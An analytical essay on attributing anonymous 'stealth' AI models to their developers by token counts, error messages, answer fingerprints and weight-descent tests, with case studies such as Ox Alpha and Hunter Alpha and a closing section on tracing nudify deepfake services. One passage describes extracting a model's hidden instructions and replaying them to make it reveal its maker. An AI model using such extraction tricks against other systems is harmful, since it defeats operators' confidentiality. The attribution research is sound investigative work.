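| Adversary | Account and payment records | Same developer | Rarely, unless they use a reseller | Low for a new account, higher for a new legal identity |
| Adversary | Licence and upload data | Shared base, or weakly the same developer | Widely | Almost nothing |
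| Adversary | The developer that the model names | Shared base or same developer, both weakly | Sometimes, through shared bases or training data | One line of hidden instructions |
| Capability | Similar weights | Same model or shared base | By everyone who builds on that base | High, usually extensive retraining |
| Capability | Answers and writing style | Same model, or less reliably a shared base | Often among related models | Low to blur, moderate to imitate another model |
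| Capability | Token counts | Shared tokenizer | By everyone who builds on that base, and some others | High to change the tokenizer, low to alter the reported counts |
| Capability | Knowledge cutoff | None directly, but it can rule out a reference model | By most who train at about the same time | Moderate with more training, low with web search |
| Infrastructure | Accepted settings and error messages | Same serving software | Widely, through free software | Low |
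| Infrastructure | Serving capacity | None directly, but it narrows the list of developers | Rarely at the largest scale | High to build, low to conceal |
| Victim | No good counterpart | | | |

Analysts infer what a hacker wants partly from who was attacked. An anonymous model's users choose the model themselves, and there may be millions of them with nothing in common. The closest counterpart to a hacker's victim would be the target of a hidden fault. For example, a model might write insecure code only for one company's products. Most releases presumably contain no such fault, so analysts have less evidence about a developer's motive than about a hacker's.

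### Token counts

*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a blog post about an earlier stealth model, explains how to identify a model's tokenizer without direct access to it. Suppose one tokenizer encodes "elephant" as one token and another needs four. The analyst sends "hello", then "hello elephant", and checks whether the token count rises by one or four. Subtracting the first count from the second cancels out the tokens in any hidden instructions, as long as those instructions stay the same.

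The post compared the anonymous model's token counts for 17 pieces of text with the counts from four known tokenizers. The tokenizer of GLM-4, a Z.ai model, matched on 16, but each of the other three matched on at least 10. Six of the texts, including "Hello, world!", gave the same count under all four tokenizers, so they couldn't distinguish between them. Only two texts matched GLM-4 alone: a string of 15 digits and a control marker that GLM models use. These two deserve most of the weight, just as rare malware counts for more than a common tool when analysts compare intrusions.

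Short texts can also match by coincidence. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that three unrelated model families differed from an anonymous model by a constant number of tokens on short prompts, which is what a shared tokenizer would produce. The pattern disappeared with longer texts. The paper also warns that a platform between the user and the model can alter the token counts it reports.

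Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested the method on 24 pairs of hosted models, using half to set the rules and half to check them. Matching token counts were good evidence that two models shared a tokenizer and message format, but models in the same family can have different counts. About 16% of the calls in the final check returned an error or no count.

Developers tend to keep a tokenizer for a long time, because a model learns separate weights for each token and needs retraining if the tokens change. But they sometimes replace it. Willison (2026) noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to be the first Claude model with a new tokenizer. An analyst who relied on token counts would have separated it from Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic developed both.

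### Settings, servers and accounts

Services differ in the requests they accept. Bruckner found that several companies' services rejected any request that limited the answer to fewer than 16 tokens. Users could not switch off reasoning in some of OpenAI's models, and one model's only provider returned an error for every question about numbers. Such quirks can be distinctive, but they often come from the service rather than the model. Two developers who use the same free serving software will probably return the same error messages, and either could change them without changing the model.

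*Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) describes modelprint, a free tool that sends nine technical probes to a hosted model and compares the responses with those of known models. The tool's author warns that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because one company can serve two different models on the same system.

Serving capacity is harder to fake. OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered Ox Alpha, advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, or more than a billion a second. Even a fraction of that would rule out a hobbyist, but it would leave many companies, including any that can rent enough computers. The figure is also only what OpenCode advertised, not a measurement. A developer who wants to look small can impose tight usage limits.

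Account and payment records are the most direct evidence of a shared developer, but outsiders rarely see them. A stealth model's host knows who developed it, but a site that hosts downloadable models may have only an email address and connection logs, which could lead to a reseller or a false name. As in hacking cases, investigators with legal powers may be able to demand records that a researcher can't.

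The public upload page offers weaker clues. Upload times may hint at a time zone, as build times did for APT28, but FireEye had 140 files and an anonymous developer may upload only one. Some licences require anyone who modifies a model to keep the original terms, so the licence can point to the base model, but the uploader can omit or replace it. Release habits are another possible clue. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* lists a pattern of live-testing unreleased models among the early evidence of who developed Ox Alpha. Riley notes that at least two Chinese companies have released previews anonymously, so the habit alone can't identify either.

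### What the model knows and says

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest events in its training data, and *KBF* (2026) proposes using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. A cutoff is most useful for ruling out candidates. If an anonymous model can describe events in May without searching the web, it isn't an unmodified copy of a model whose data ended in January. But many companies train models in the same months, and hidden text can make a model seem more up to date than it is. Parikh found five models that gave the correct date even though he hadn't supplied it and the billed token counts were too low to include hidden text. The models must have received the date some other way, perhaps in unbilled text.

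Investigators can ask a model who made it, but whoever runs the model can easily control the answer. In *Ox Alpha is GLM*, the marketing company DEJAN describes extracting a model's hidden instructions, which told it to say only that it was "ox-alpha" from an undisclosed organisation. When the company sent those instructions back as an ordinary message, the model replied that it was GLM, made by Z.ai. Such replies are only suggestive, because models make things up, and a model trained on another model's answers may repeat that model's name. Parikh tested a service sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash that named DeepSeek in its replies, but its reasoning text mentioned an instruction that it was "trained by Google". He could not establish which model it was.

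A model's statement about itself is more convincing when unrelated evidence supports it. Parikh also tested a service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick whose answers closely matched those of Google's Gemma 4. It called itself Gemma 4 in two out of three replies. For three test messages, it billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as Gemma 4 does, whereas Llama 4 Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Together, this evidence strongly suggests that the service was running Gemma 4, but it doesn't show who ran the service, since anyone can download Gemma 4.

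### Recognising a model from its answers

Parikh's method is to ask models simple questions, such as "Name a smell", and request a one-word reply. Most models give the same few answers, but each also has some unusual ones that it tends to repeat. For example, one may answer "petrichor" where most answer "lavender". Parikh asked 94 models up to 96 questions, eight times each, and recorded how often each model gave each answer.

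To identify an unknown model, he calculates a score for each reference model by adding up this quantity over all the unknown model's answers:

log [(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

Here *n* is the number of times the reference model gave that answer, *N* is the number of times it answered the question, and *V* is one more than the number of different answers the models gave between them. The 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model. The reference model with the highest score is the best match.

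Suppose the unknown model outputs "petrichor", *N* is 8 and *V* is 20. The value inside the brackets is 6.1/10, or 0.61, for a reference model that produced this answer six times, and 0.1/10, or 0.01, for one that never produced it. This one answer favours the first model by 61 to 1. If, when asked for a colour, the first model had produced "blue" seven times out of eight and the second all eight times, "blue" would favour the second by only 1.14 to 1. The method gives more weight to rare answers without anyone choosing the weights.

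Parikh identified the exact model 92.5% of the time using one answer to each of 40 questions, but only 54.5% of the time using ten answers. He also tested ten of the models under code names through a different host, and identified all ten using the full set of questions. A hidden instruction telling the model it was "a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and one giving it a name and persona lowered it by 9 to 16.

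Longer answers contain more evidence of style. Bruckner cites earlier work that identified, with 97% accuracy, which of five models had written a full chat answer. But a developer could fake its model's answers to cast suspicion on a rival. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, cite an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

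Further training may or may not change a model's answers enough to hide its origin. Bruckner found that Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base, still gave answers closest to those of three DeepSeek models. But a model that NVIDIA built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of the Qwen models than to those of any Llama. Models from Xiaomi and inclusionAI also grouped with the Qwen models, although Bruckner did not classify them as Qwen models. When he assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, he was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Matching answers are therefore fairly good evidence that two services run the same model, but much weaker evidence that two models share a base.

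### Testing whether one model descends from another

Analysts who have the weights can test a model's descent much more reliably. Developers usually start training a model from random numbers, and some trace of these remains in the finished weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates a p-value, the probability that two models' weights would look at least as similar as they do if the models had separate random starting points.

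The researchers tried several versions of the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Twelve were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, meaning they were trained further for a particular purpose, and the other nine were trained independently. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) used a different measure to compare Llama 2 with three known descendants and seven independent models of the same size and design. The descendants scored 0.996, 0.995 and 0.336, while no independent model scored above 0.00005, so even the weakest match was clear. An analyst who compared only architectures would have matched all ten models to Llama 2, seven of them wrongly.

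Fine-tuning therefore does not usually hide a model's descent from these tests, but distillation, or training a new model on an old one's answers, does. *Independence Tests for Language Models* counts a distilled model as independent because it has its own random starting point, however closely it copies the original's behaviour. Someone who took an unfinished model and did most of the training themselves might also be hard to catch. *SeedPrints* found that existing fingerprints become unreliable during the main phase of training, because they depend on features that emerge only after a lot of it.

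Analysts have to use a hosted model's outputs to test whether it descends from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends the same varied prompts to the suspected descendant, the suspected parent and several unrelated models. Unrelated models sometimes give the same output by chance, so the suspected descendant has to match the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches the closest unrelated model. The test works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so it should work less well after heavy retraining of the kind that made NVIDIA's model resemble Qwen.

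Strange inputs can also help identify a model. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how certain odd tokens made OpenAI's GPT-3 models behave erratically. The base models and the versions trained to follow instructions showed similar erratic behavior, which made it possible to match them.

### Models that nobody has seen before

A new anonymous model may not match any reference model. Parikh's method would still pick one, probably the most closely related, and he has not tested a way to reject bad matches. The same flaw led some malware classifiers to assign Gorgon Group's files to Russian groups.

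In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by asking models for random sequences of two symbols. Models are bad at producing random sequences, and their attempts show characteristic patterns. The researchers measured 57 statistics of each sequence and trained a classifier to recognise 237 "instances", which were 25 models under different settings and hidden instructions, along with some compressed versions and some with weights edited to stop them refusing requests. They hid some known instances during training to teach the system what an unfamiliar one looks like.

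When every instance was in the reference set, 32 queries identified the right one 77% of the time. When 10% of the instances were missing, the system flagged only 41% of the samples from those instances as unknown. Of all the samples it flagged, 77% came from instances it should have recognised. The researchers call this an open problem.

The main reason was that most of the missing instances had close relatives in the reference set. In 91% of cases, the system's best match differed from the true instance in only one respect, such as the temperature setting, which controls how varied the answers are. Performance improved when the researchers removed close relatives. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) found a similar problem with image generators. Unfamiliar generators were hardest to recognise as unfamiliar when they were fine-tuned (further trained) versions of a known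 one.

Other researchers have done better on easier versions of the problem. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) disguised multiple-choice questions as the checks websites use to keep out bots. When all 25 models were in the reference set, ten questions were enough to identify the right one 99% of the time on average.

Wang and colleagues watched how models behaved as coding agents, including whether they checked their own edits, how they recovered from temporary failures and what they did when instructions conflicted with tests. They identified 91% to 99% of samples when all 24 models were in the reference set. When the test included unfamiliar models from the same families, they got about 80% right, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar models. These habits resemble a hacker's TTPs, but they belong to the model rather than its developer. A developer who switches to another base model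 may therefore release a model with quite different habits, while a hacking team can keep its own when it changes tools.

An analyst who recognises that two models are unfamiliar must still work out whether they belong together. *Face-trace* (2026) tried this with artificial images of faces, sorting those from unfamiliar generators into ten clusters. About 88% of the images were in a cluster where their own generator was the most common. The main errors were splitting one generator, DALL-E 1, into two clusters and merging images from an NVIDIA generator with those from a Tencent one. Intrusion analysts make the same two kinds of error. The result is encouraging, but the clusters represent generators, so an analyst would still need other evidence to connect two generators to one developer.

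### Why a popular base model causes false merges

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) collected 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5 7B, a widely used open base model. Some were fine-tuned versions and others were merged models, which average the weights of several models. Some had missing or incomplete ancestry records. Finding that two anonymous models share such a base model is rather like finding that two intruders used the same hacking tool, such as Cobalt Strike or Winnti, which many groups share.

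Suppose an analyst puts the odds that two anonymous releases have the same developer at 1 to 50. Releases from one developer share a base model 90% of the time, and releases from different developers share one 30% of the time because one base is so popular. A match then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, giving 3 to 50, a probability of about 6%. If only 1% of releases from different developers shared a base, a match would multiply the odds by 90, and the probability would be about 64%.

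The analyst can easily count this evidence more than once. Two models with the same base will often have the same tokenizer and a similar knowledge cutoff. If the analyst treats the base, tokenizer and cutoff as three independent matches and multiplies the odds by 3 for each, odds of 1 to 50 become 27 to 50, or about 35%. Yet all three matches may be there because two unrelated developers downloaded the same base model.

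To avoid this, the analyst should set aside what the models inherited from their base and compare what the developers added. For downloadable models, that means looking for similar changes to the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes models with independent origins, models from one series and models with a shared base, and then looks for finer differences among the last group. Even so, a lightly fine-tuned model may leave little to compare, because it consists almost entirely of its base. Analysts tracking hackers have more evidence, because a hacking tool is only one part of an intrusion and they can still look at the servers, targets and timing.

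Descent from the same unreleased base is much better evidence that two models have the same developer, because only the company that trained the base, its partners or someone who stole the weights could have built on it.

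## Testing the method on anonymous models whose makers were later confirmed

Stealth models are a good test of these methods because outsiders publish guesses about who made them, and the developer often comes forward soon afterwards. The table lists seven such models.

| Anonymous release | First appeared | Platform | Leading public guess | Developer and model | Days to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
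| Quasar Alpha | 2025 | OpenRouter | No clear record | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Unclear |
| Pony Alpha | 6 February 2026 | OpenRouter | Z.ai | Z.ai, GLM-5 | 5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | OpenRouter | DeepSeek | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 to 20 |
| HappyHorse | April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | No clear record | Alibaba | A few |
| Elephant Alpha | April 2026 | OpenRouter | No clear record | Ant Group, Ling-2.6-flash | Unclear |
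| Owl Alpha | By August 2026 | Probably OpenRouter | No clear record | Meituan, LongCat 2.0 | Unclear |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | OpenRouter and OpenCode | Z.ai | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 |

Some of these identities are better documented than others. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports that OpenRouter's own pages now describe Pony, Hunter and Elephant Alpha as early versions of the named models. Alibaba acknowledged HappyHorse, a video model that had reached the top of a public ranking, as its own, and Z.ai did the same for Ox Alpha. The entries for Owl Alpha and Quasar Alpha rest on a timeline by a start-up founder who posts as lizikk_zhu, which 张 repeats in *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上*. xAI and NVIDIA have also tested models anonymously on OpenRouter.

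People can still get a model's identity wrong after it has been identified. *Stealth models*, a personal blog post, says that Quasar Alpha was GPT-5, which is the wrong model from the right developer. The blogger had asked the model to build a website about itself and recognised the blue and purple design.

Pony Alpha was a fairly easy case because developers already expected Z.ai to release GLM-5 in February. *Identifying Pony Alpha* used token counts to check that rumour. Every text matched GLM-4's tokenizer except a string of three emoji, which took 7 tokens instead of GLM-4's 9. The post interpreted this as a sign that Z.ai had slightly updated the tokenizer for a newer model. Its identification was correct, but this interpretation of the mismatch was generous, since a different developer's tokenizer would also produce some mismatches. By then, according to Particle News' *AI model race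 accelerates into Lunar New Year*, developers widely believed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5. Z.ai's shares had risen about 60% in two days, after that speculation and some discoveries about GLM-5's design.

### Hunter Alpha

A month later, similar reasoning led many developers to mistake Hunter Alpha, which appeared on 11 March, for V4, the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, a Reuters story from 18 March, sets out their evidence. The listing advertised a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of a million tokens. Both figures fitted what Chinese media expected of V4. In Reuters' tests, Hunter Alpha's answers described it as a Chinese model and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Daniel Dewhurst,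 an AI engineer, thought the model's reasoning style was probably the strongest sign, because that is hard to disguise.

This evidence was weaker than it looked. The specifications matched rumours about V4, but nobody outside DeepSeek could examine V4 itself. A shared knowledge cutoff and a model's description of itself are both weak evidence of who developed it. Reasoning style is better evidence in principle, but another developer can copy it through distillation.

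Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek's V4. He had found that it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and showed signs of a different architecture. He was right, though he didn't say who made it. Before the end of March, Xiaomi, better known for its phones, said that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

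In August, five months after Xiaomi had claimed Hunter Alpha as its own, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still described the model as the debut of DeepSeek's V4. The newsletter then cited that error as a reason to consider DeepSeek a candidate for Ox Alpha. One wrong link in an intrusion cluster leads to other wrong links in the same way.

Another theory was that Hunter Alpha came from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) reported that the "same anonymous OpenRouter provider account" had released Pony Alpha, by then a confirmed Zhipu model. On that basis, it presented GLM-6 as one possible identity for Hunter Alpha, but it also gave the case for DeepSeek.

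But the "account" was almost certainly OpenRouter's own label for anonymous models. "Identifying Pony Alpha" shows that Pony Alpha's identifier began with "openrouter". OpenRouter later used the label "Stealth" instead. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page looks like a page for a single provider, but according to its text, an anonymous third party develops and operates the model listed there. At one point three models, including Ox Alpha, shared the label. The label therefore shows only that a developer used OpenRouter's service for anonymous previews, and we now know that both Z.ai and Xiaomi did.

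This was the closest anyone came to linking two anonymous releases through something they shared, and it would have been a false merge. A hacking analyst would make a similar mistake by attributing every attack sent through a commercial relay to one customer. The word "Alpha" in a codename is also a poor clue, since OpenAI, Xiaomi, Ant Group and Z.ai have all used it for their releases.

### Ox Alpha

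Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August, six days after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. By the next day, someone had sent 11 short texts to ten models and compared the token counts. AI普瑞斯's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) reports that Ox Alpha's counts matched GLM's on all 11 texts, while no other developer's model matched on more than four. A text made of numbers came to 29 tokens in both Ox Alpha and GLM but 98 in DeepSeek's model.

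Others soon got similar results. Riley reported on 23 August that the modelprint tool matched Ox Alpha with GLM-5.3 on six of nine probes, including all four that counted tokens. No other developer's best candidate matched on more than two of those four. The next day the research firm CTGT published an exact match on 11 token counts, for texts that included Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji. TinyFish's *221000 developers sent their code to a model* mentions another test with 30 matches out of 30.

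These results mostly confirm the same fact, that Ox Alpha used a GLM tokenizer, so together they are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. Z.ai had already published the weights of earlier GLM models, so another developer could have used that tokenizer too.

Several other clues did not depend on the tokenizer:

- *Accepted settings.* OpenRouter publishes the settings that each hosted model accepts. GLM-5.3 had switched to a new, more restricted set two days before Ox Alpha appeared with almost the same one. In an analysis dated 23 August, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* compared 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue and found that only GLM-5.3 and an entry for the latest GLM model had the same configuration as Ox Alpha.
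- *Error messages.* According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, CTGT found that Ox Alpha returned the same unusual complaint about "incorrect role information" as GLM models on Z.ai's servers. Other testers recognised Z.ai's numbered error codes, and one found a software error report that pointed to its systems.
- *Video.* lizikk_zhu sent the same videos to Ox Alpha and to GLM-5V-Turbo, a Z.ai model that can process them. The token counts matched each time, even when the length and resolution changed. Two developers working separately would have had to make the same choices about how to sample frames and how to adjust for both length and resolution.

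The video test and the error messages are probably the strongest of this evidence. A developer who builds on a downloaded GLM model gets its tokenizer but not Z.ai's servers. But the error messages could also mean that Z.ai was hosting the model for somebody else.

### The case for Microsoft

Others examined the same tokenizer and reached a different conclusion. The technology site tbreak reported that the researcher Robert Lukoszko had matched it with Microsoft's Phi and MAI models and ruled out the leading Chinese developers. Wccftech, another technology site, first favoured Z.ai but then switched to Microsoft. "What we know about preview model Ox Alpha" said that the model used cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, and that this undercut theories that the model was Chinese.

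Similar tokenizers could explain the two conflicting readings. In a 2024 paper on the GLM-4 models, Z.ai's researchers wrote that they had built the tokenizer by merging new Chinese and multilingual tokens with those of cl100k_base. If Z.ai kept that design, many English texts would produce the same token counts under both tokenizers, and a tester who relied on them could easily mistake one for the other. Texts in Chinese or Korean would distinguish them much better, because Z.ai had added its own tokens for those languages. tbreak reports Lukoszko's conclusion without his counts, so it's hard to know whether this caused his error.

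The rival theory did raise some doubt. On 22 August, The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* still called Z.ai the leading candidate but described the guessing as inconclusive. Some testers suspected Xiaomi because it had made Hunter Alpha and because the new model had a tokenizer error resembling one in Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5.

Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that it had made Ox Alpha. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, the first in the GLM-5 series built to process images and video as well as text. Several testers had come close, expecting an unreleased version of GLM-5.3 that could process images. "Auditing Anonymous AI Models" notes that testers who relied on the limits of the model's knowledge picked the older GLM-5 as the closest match, while the accepted settings pointed correctly to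 the 5.3 line.

The advertised capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day turned out to be a poor clue. TinyFish had taken it as a sign of spending on the scale of the largest cloud companies. Z.ai said it had served every request on Chinese-made chips. In the seven days to 25 August, Ox Alpha processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, less than a quarter of the advertised capacity for a single day. Ox Alpha also handled requests from OpenCode's users, but outsiders could not tell how much of the capacity was real.

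A wrong guess could have mattered to users. In January 2025, the US government had added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. A business that trusted the Microsoft theory might have sent its code to a company its lawyers would have told it to avoid.

### How often the leading guess was right

Only three of the seven releases have a clear record of the leading guess. That guess was right for Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha and wrong for Hunter Alpha. Three releases are too few to say much about the true success rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 9% to 99%.

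Both correct guesses were also about the same company, Z.ai. Testers who suspected Z.ai in August knew that it had released Pony Alpha anonymously in February, and they had a series of GLM models to compare with Ox Alpha. These two cases are not much evidence that people could recognise a developer with fewer public models or a less distinctive tokenizer.

The score for Ox Alpha also depends on the day the guess was recorded. The leading guess on 21 August was Z.ai, but a reader of "What we know about preview model Ox Alpha" could reasonably have guessed Microsoft. After the announcement, OODA Loop's *Surprise* carried a report that the answer was what "many had expected". That was true, but the doubts are easier to forget once the answer is known.

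The missing records could bias the result in either direction. Some successes may go unreported because a model identified within an hour isn't much of a story, and people who guess wrong have little reason to publicise it. A fairer test would collect dated guesses, with probabilities, before the developer comes forward, and include releases that attract little attention.

Token counts did rather better than the leading guesses. They pointed to Z.ai for both Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha, and away from DeepSeek for Hunter Alpha, although one reading of them wrongly linked Ox Alpha to Microsoft. The worst mistakes about Hunter Alpha came from guessing based on which company was due to release a similar model. That approach had worked for Pony Alpha a month earlier, which probably made people trust it more.

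All of these developers meant to come forward, which made them easier to identify than someone who wanted to stay hidden. 极客公园 cites Alex Atallah, a co-founder of OpenRouter, as saying that Quasar Alpha's preview was meant to show how people used and judged a model without knowing who had made it. A developer with that aim needs to conceal its name for a week or two, so it has little reason to replace a tokenizer or rewrite its error messages. Z.ai gave Ox Alpha a hidden instruction not to reveal where it came from but left its usual error messages in place, which a developer serious about hiding could easily have changed.

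The sample also leaves out every developer who never comes forward, because the method's answer can't be checked in those cases. According to TinyFish, Ox Alpha was the fifth stealth model on OpenRouter in six months, and developers had eventually claimed the other four. OpenRouter listed Crouton Alpha on 3 November 2026, and its page still showed an anonymous provider that month.

### If no GLM model had been public

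Both correct guesses matched an anonymous model with a company's public ones. Analysts who track hackers often can't do this. When FireEye assembled the APT28 cluster, it had no malware that the GRU had published under its own name, so its analysts had to compare intrusions with each other. A closer test would be whether anyone could have worked out that Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha came from the same developer if Z.ai had never released a GLM model openly.

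Without GLM in the comparison, testers could probably still have seen that Ox Alpha was unfamiliar. The best match in the first test would have been four texts out of 11, and the search of OpenRouter's catalogue would have found no other model with the same configuration. But some people would have insisted on choosing from the known developers, and Microsoft would have looked like a better candidate than it did. Pony Alpha would have been harder to judge, because Qwen 2.5's tokenizer matched it on 11 of 17 texts, and a careless tester might have accepted that as a match.

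To link two unfamiliar models, a tester would need to compare them directly. Pony Alpha appeared more than six months before Ox Alpha, but "Identifying Pony Alpha" makes the comparison possible because it published Pony Alpha's raw token counts as well as the number of matches. In August, anyone could have sent the same 17 texts to Ox Alpha and compared the counts, even if Pony Alpha was no longer available. If the post had reported only "16 out of 17 for GLM-4", the result would have been useless in a world without GLM-4.

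The counts for Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha would probably have agreed closely, because Pony Alpha was a version of GLM-5 and CTGT found that Ox Alpha matched the tokenizer of the GLM-5 series exactly. This is an inference, since the testers of the two models used different texts. If nobody could download a GLM model, a match would also have been stronger evidence than it is in reality, suggesting the same company or a close partner, because another developer could not simply have copied the tokenizer.

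Much of the remaining evidence would have failed to link Ox Alpha to Pony Alpha, or even suggested that they had different makers. Earlier GLM models lacked the restricted settings that tied Ox Alpha to GLM-5.3, because Z.ai introduced them only in August. A tester who gave the settings a lot of weight would have had a reason to separate Ox Alpha from Pony Alpha. Pony Alpha was also listed with a context window of 200,000 tokens, and Ox Alpha with one of more than a million.

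The weights might not have helped either, even if someone had obtained them. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka compares Ox Alpha with GLM-5.2, a later model in Pony Alpha's series. Ox Alpha has 320 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. Ox Alpha also uses a different mixture of attention layers, which relate each token to others in the text, and has a component for processing images. Two models from one company need not share a starting point, and these two differ so much in design that a test of descent might well have found nothing.

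One-word answers are not much better. Tosea's *GLM 5 Behavioral Fingerprint*, which presents some of Bruckner's data, shows that GLM-5 answered 42 all 28 times in one test that asked for a random number. Tosea's *GLM 5.2 Behavioral Fingerprint* shows that the later model gave 42 in 25 of 29 answers. The preference persisted between releases, but many language models favour 42, so it is weak evidence of who made a model. GLM-5.2's most common colour, cerulean, is a more unusual answer, but it came up only 9 times out of 28. Neither page covers Ox Alpha, whose different design and training may have changed these preferences further.

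Error messages might have been the strongest evidence linking the two models. If both had returned the same unusual codes and the same error about roles, they would probably have been running on the same company's servers. But a tester could have compared the messages only if someone had saved Pony Alpha's in February, and "Identifying Pony Alpha" records none. Testers who expect to match a model with a known company within days have little reason to save error messages. Someone trying to link a model to a future release would need to save as much as possible while it was still online.

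Five of the releases in the table, Pony, Hunter, Elephant, Owl and Ox Alpha, appeared in 2026, probably all on OpenRouter. They form ten pairs, and only Pony and Ox Alpha share a developer, so grouping all five by the platform's label would produce one correct link and nine false ones.

Suppose the odds that any two of the anonymous models share a developer are 1 to 9, and that models share a tokenizer 90% of the time when they come from the same developer and 5% of the time when they don't. A matching tokenizer then multiplies the odds by 18, raising them to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If the models' error messages also matched, and such a match were ten times as likely for models from the same developer as for models from different developers, the odds would rise to 20 to 1, or about 95%. The percentages are invented, and the starting odds depend on knowing who made the models, which was confirmed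 only later.

An analyst could have recorded a possible link between Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha from the evidence people saved. In Unit 42's terms, that might have been enough to open an activity cluster, but not to conclude that one developer had made both models.

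## Tracking AI developers who stay hidden

The developers of stealth models usually come forward within weeks, because they want people to know what they made. Other developers risk lawsuits, closed payment accounts or prison if identified. The best-documented of these are the operators of "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph, usually of a woman or girl, into a fake nude without her consent. Investigators have traced several of these services to companies and people, though some of those named deny involvement.

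### ClothOff and its sister sites

ClothOff is one of the most popular nudify services. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) explains how the investigative non-profit connected it with three others: Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. Each service ran copies of its site at many web addresses, and all four had strikingly similar designs. Some Undress addresses redirected visitors to ClothOff, and one site with "Nudify" in its address had an Undress banner.

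Many of the sites also listed a company as their owner. ClothOff's sites listed BS Europe OÜ, DrawNudes' listed GG Technology Ltd, and those of Undress and Nudify listed Itai Tech Ltd. But Google had saved older copies of at least three ClothOff sites, and these listed Itai Tech. An operator can edit a live page at any time but has much less control over copies saved by others.

The researchers then looked at where the sites were hosted. Some were on servers with thousands of unrelated sites, so sharing a server was little evidence of a connection. Others were on dedicated servers that hosted only a short list of domains. One of these had 35 domains with names like "Clothoff", "Undress" and "deepnudify", and most of them resolved on the same two dates in 2023. It also hosted a clone of an AI writing service, which the researchers found the operators were using to disguise payments.

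Perhaps the best link was a Coinbase account, "ClothOffAI", to which ClothOff and DrawNudes both sent customers who wanted to pay in cryptocurrency. Two strangers can easily use the same page template, but they are unlikely to collect their income in one account unless they have agreed how to divide it. None of these links involved the AI model that produced the images. Bellingcat called the four services a "loosely affiliated" network, which fits the evidence, since shared money and servers don't establish that one team wrote all the software.

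### From the network to people

Bellingcat also traced payments to individuals. ClothOff employed "dealers" who chatted with customers and told some of them to buy video-game keys from certain sellers on G2A, an online marketplace, in return for ClothOff credits. Two of the sellers' profiles listed companies, one in Delaware and one in New Zealand. An entrepreneur in Valencia was chief executive of the Delaware company and owned 96 of the New Zealand company's 100 shares. This is good evidence that he was connected to the sellers, but weaker evidence that he ran ClothOff, because someone who handles a service's payments may not control it. Bellingcat said only that he "may be" behind the network. He did not reply to its questions.

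Some of the other leads may have been false. A blog about AI published an interview with ClothOff's supposed chief executive, whose portrait appeared to be AI-generated. The blog's owner said his staff had conducted the interview by email. ClothOff's main site listed a company called BS Europe, and Bellingcat found the name of the company's owner in an Estonian register. In February 2025, a year after the article came out, the company's owner told Bellingcat that ClothOff was using the company's name without permission and that his company had never owned the sites or taken money from their users. Bellingcat added his denial to the article. Anyone can put another company's name on a web page, so a listing like this, much like a language setting in a hacker's malware, is worth following up but can't support an accusation by itself.

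*Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* describes a later investigation by the German magazine Der Spiegel that flagged four other people. A man who said he was ClothOff's spokesman denied knowing any of them. Soon after the magazine got in touch, however, ClothOff took down a database that had figured in the investigation. The timing suggests that the database was ClothOff's, but it doesn't show what the four people did.

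A New Jersey teenager's classmates used ClothOff to make fake nudes of her, and her lawyers have sued a company in the British Virgin Islands as the site's owner. According to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, the lawyers also named two people as the app's developers, who apparently live in Minsk.

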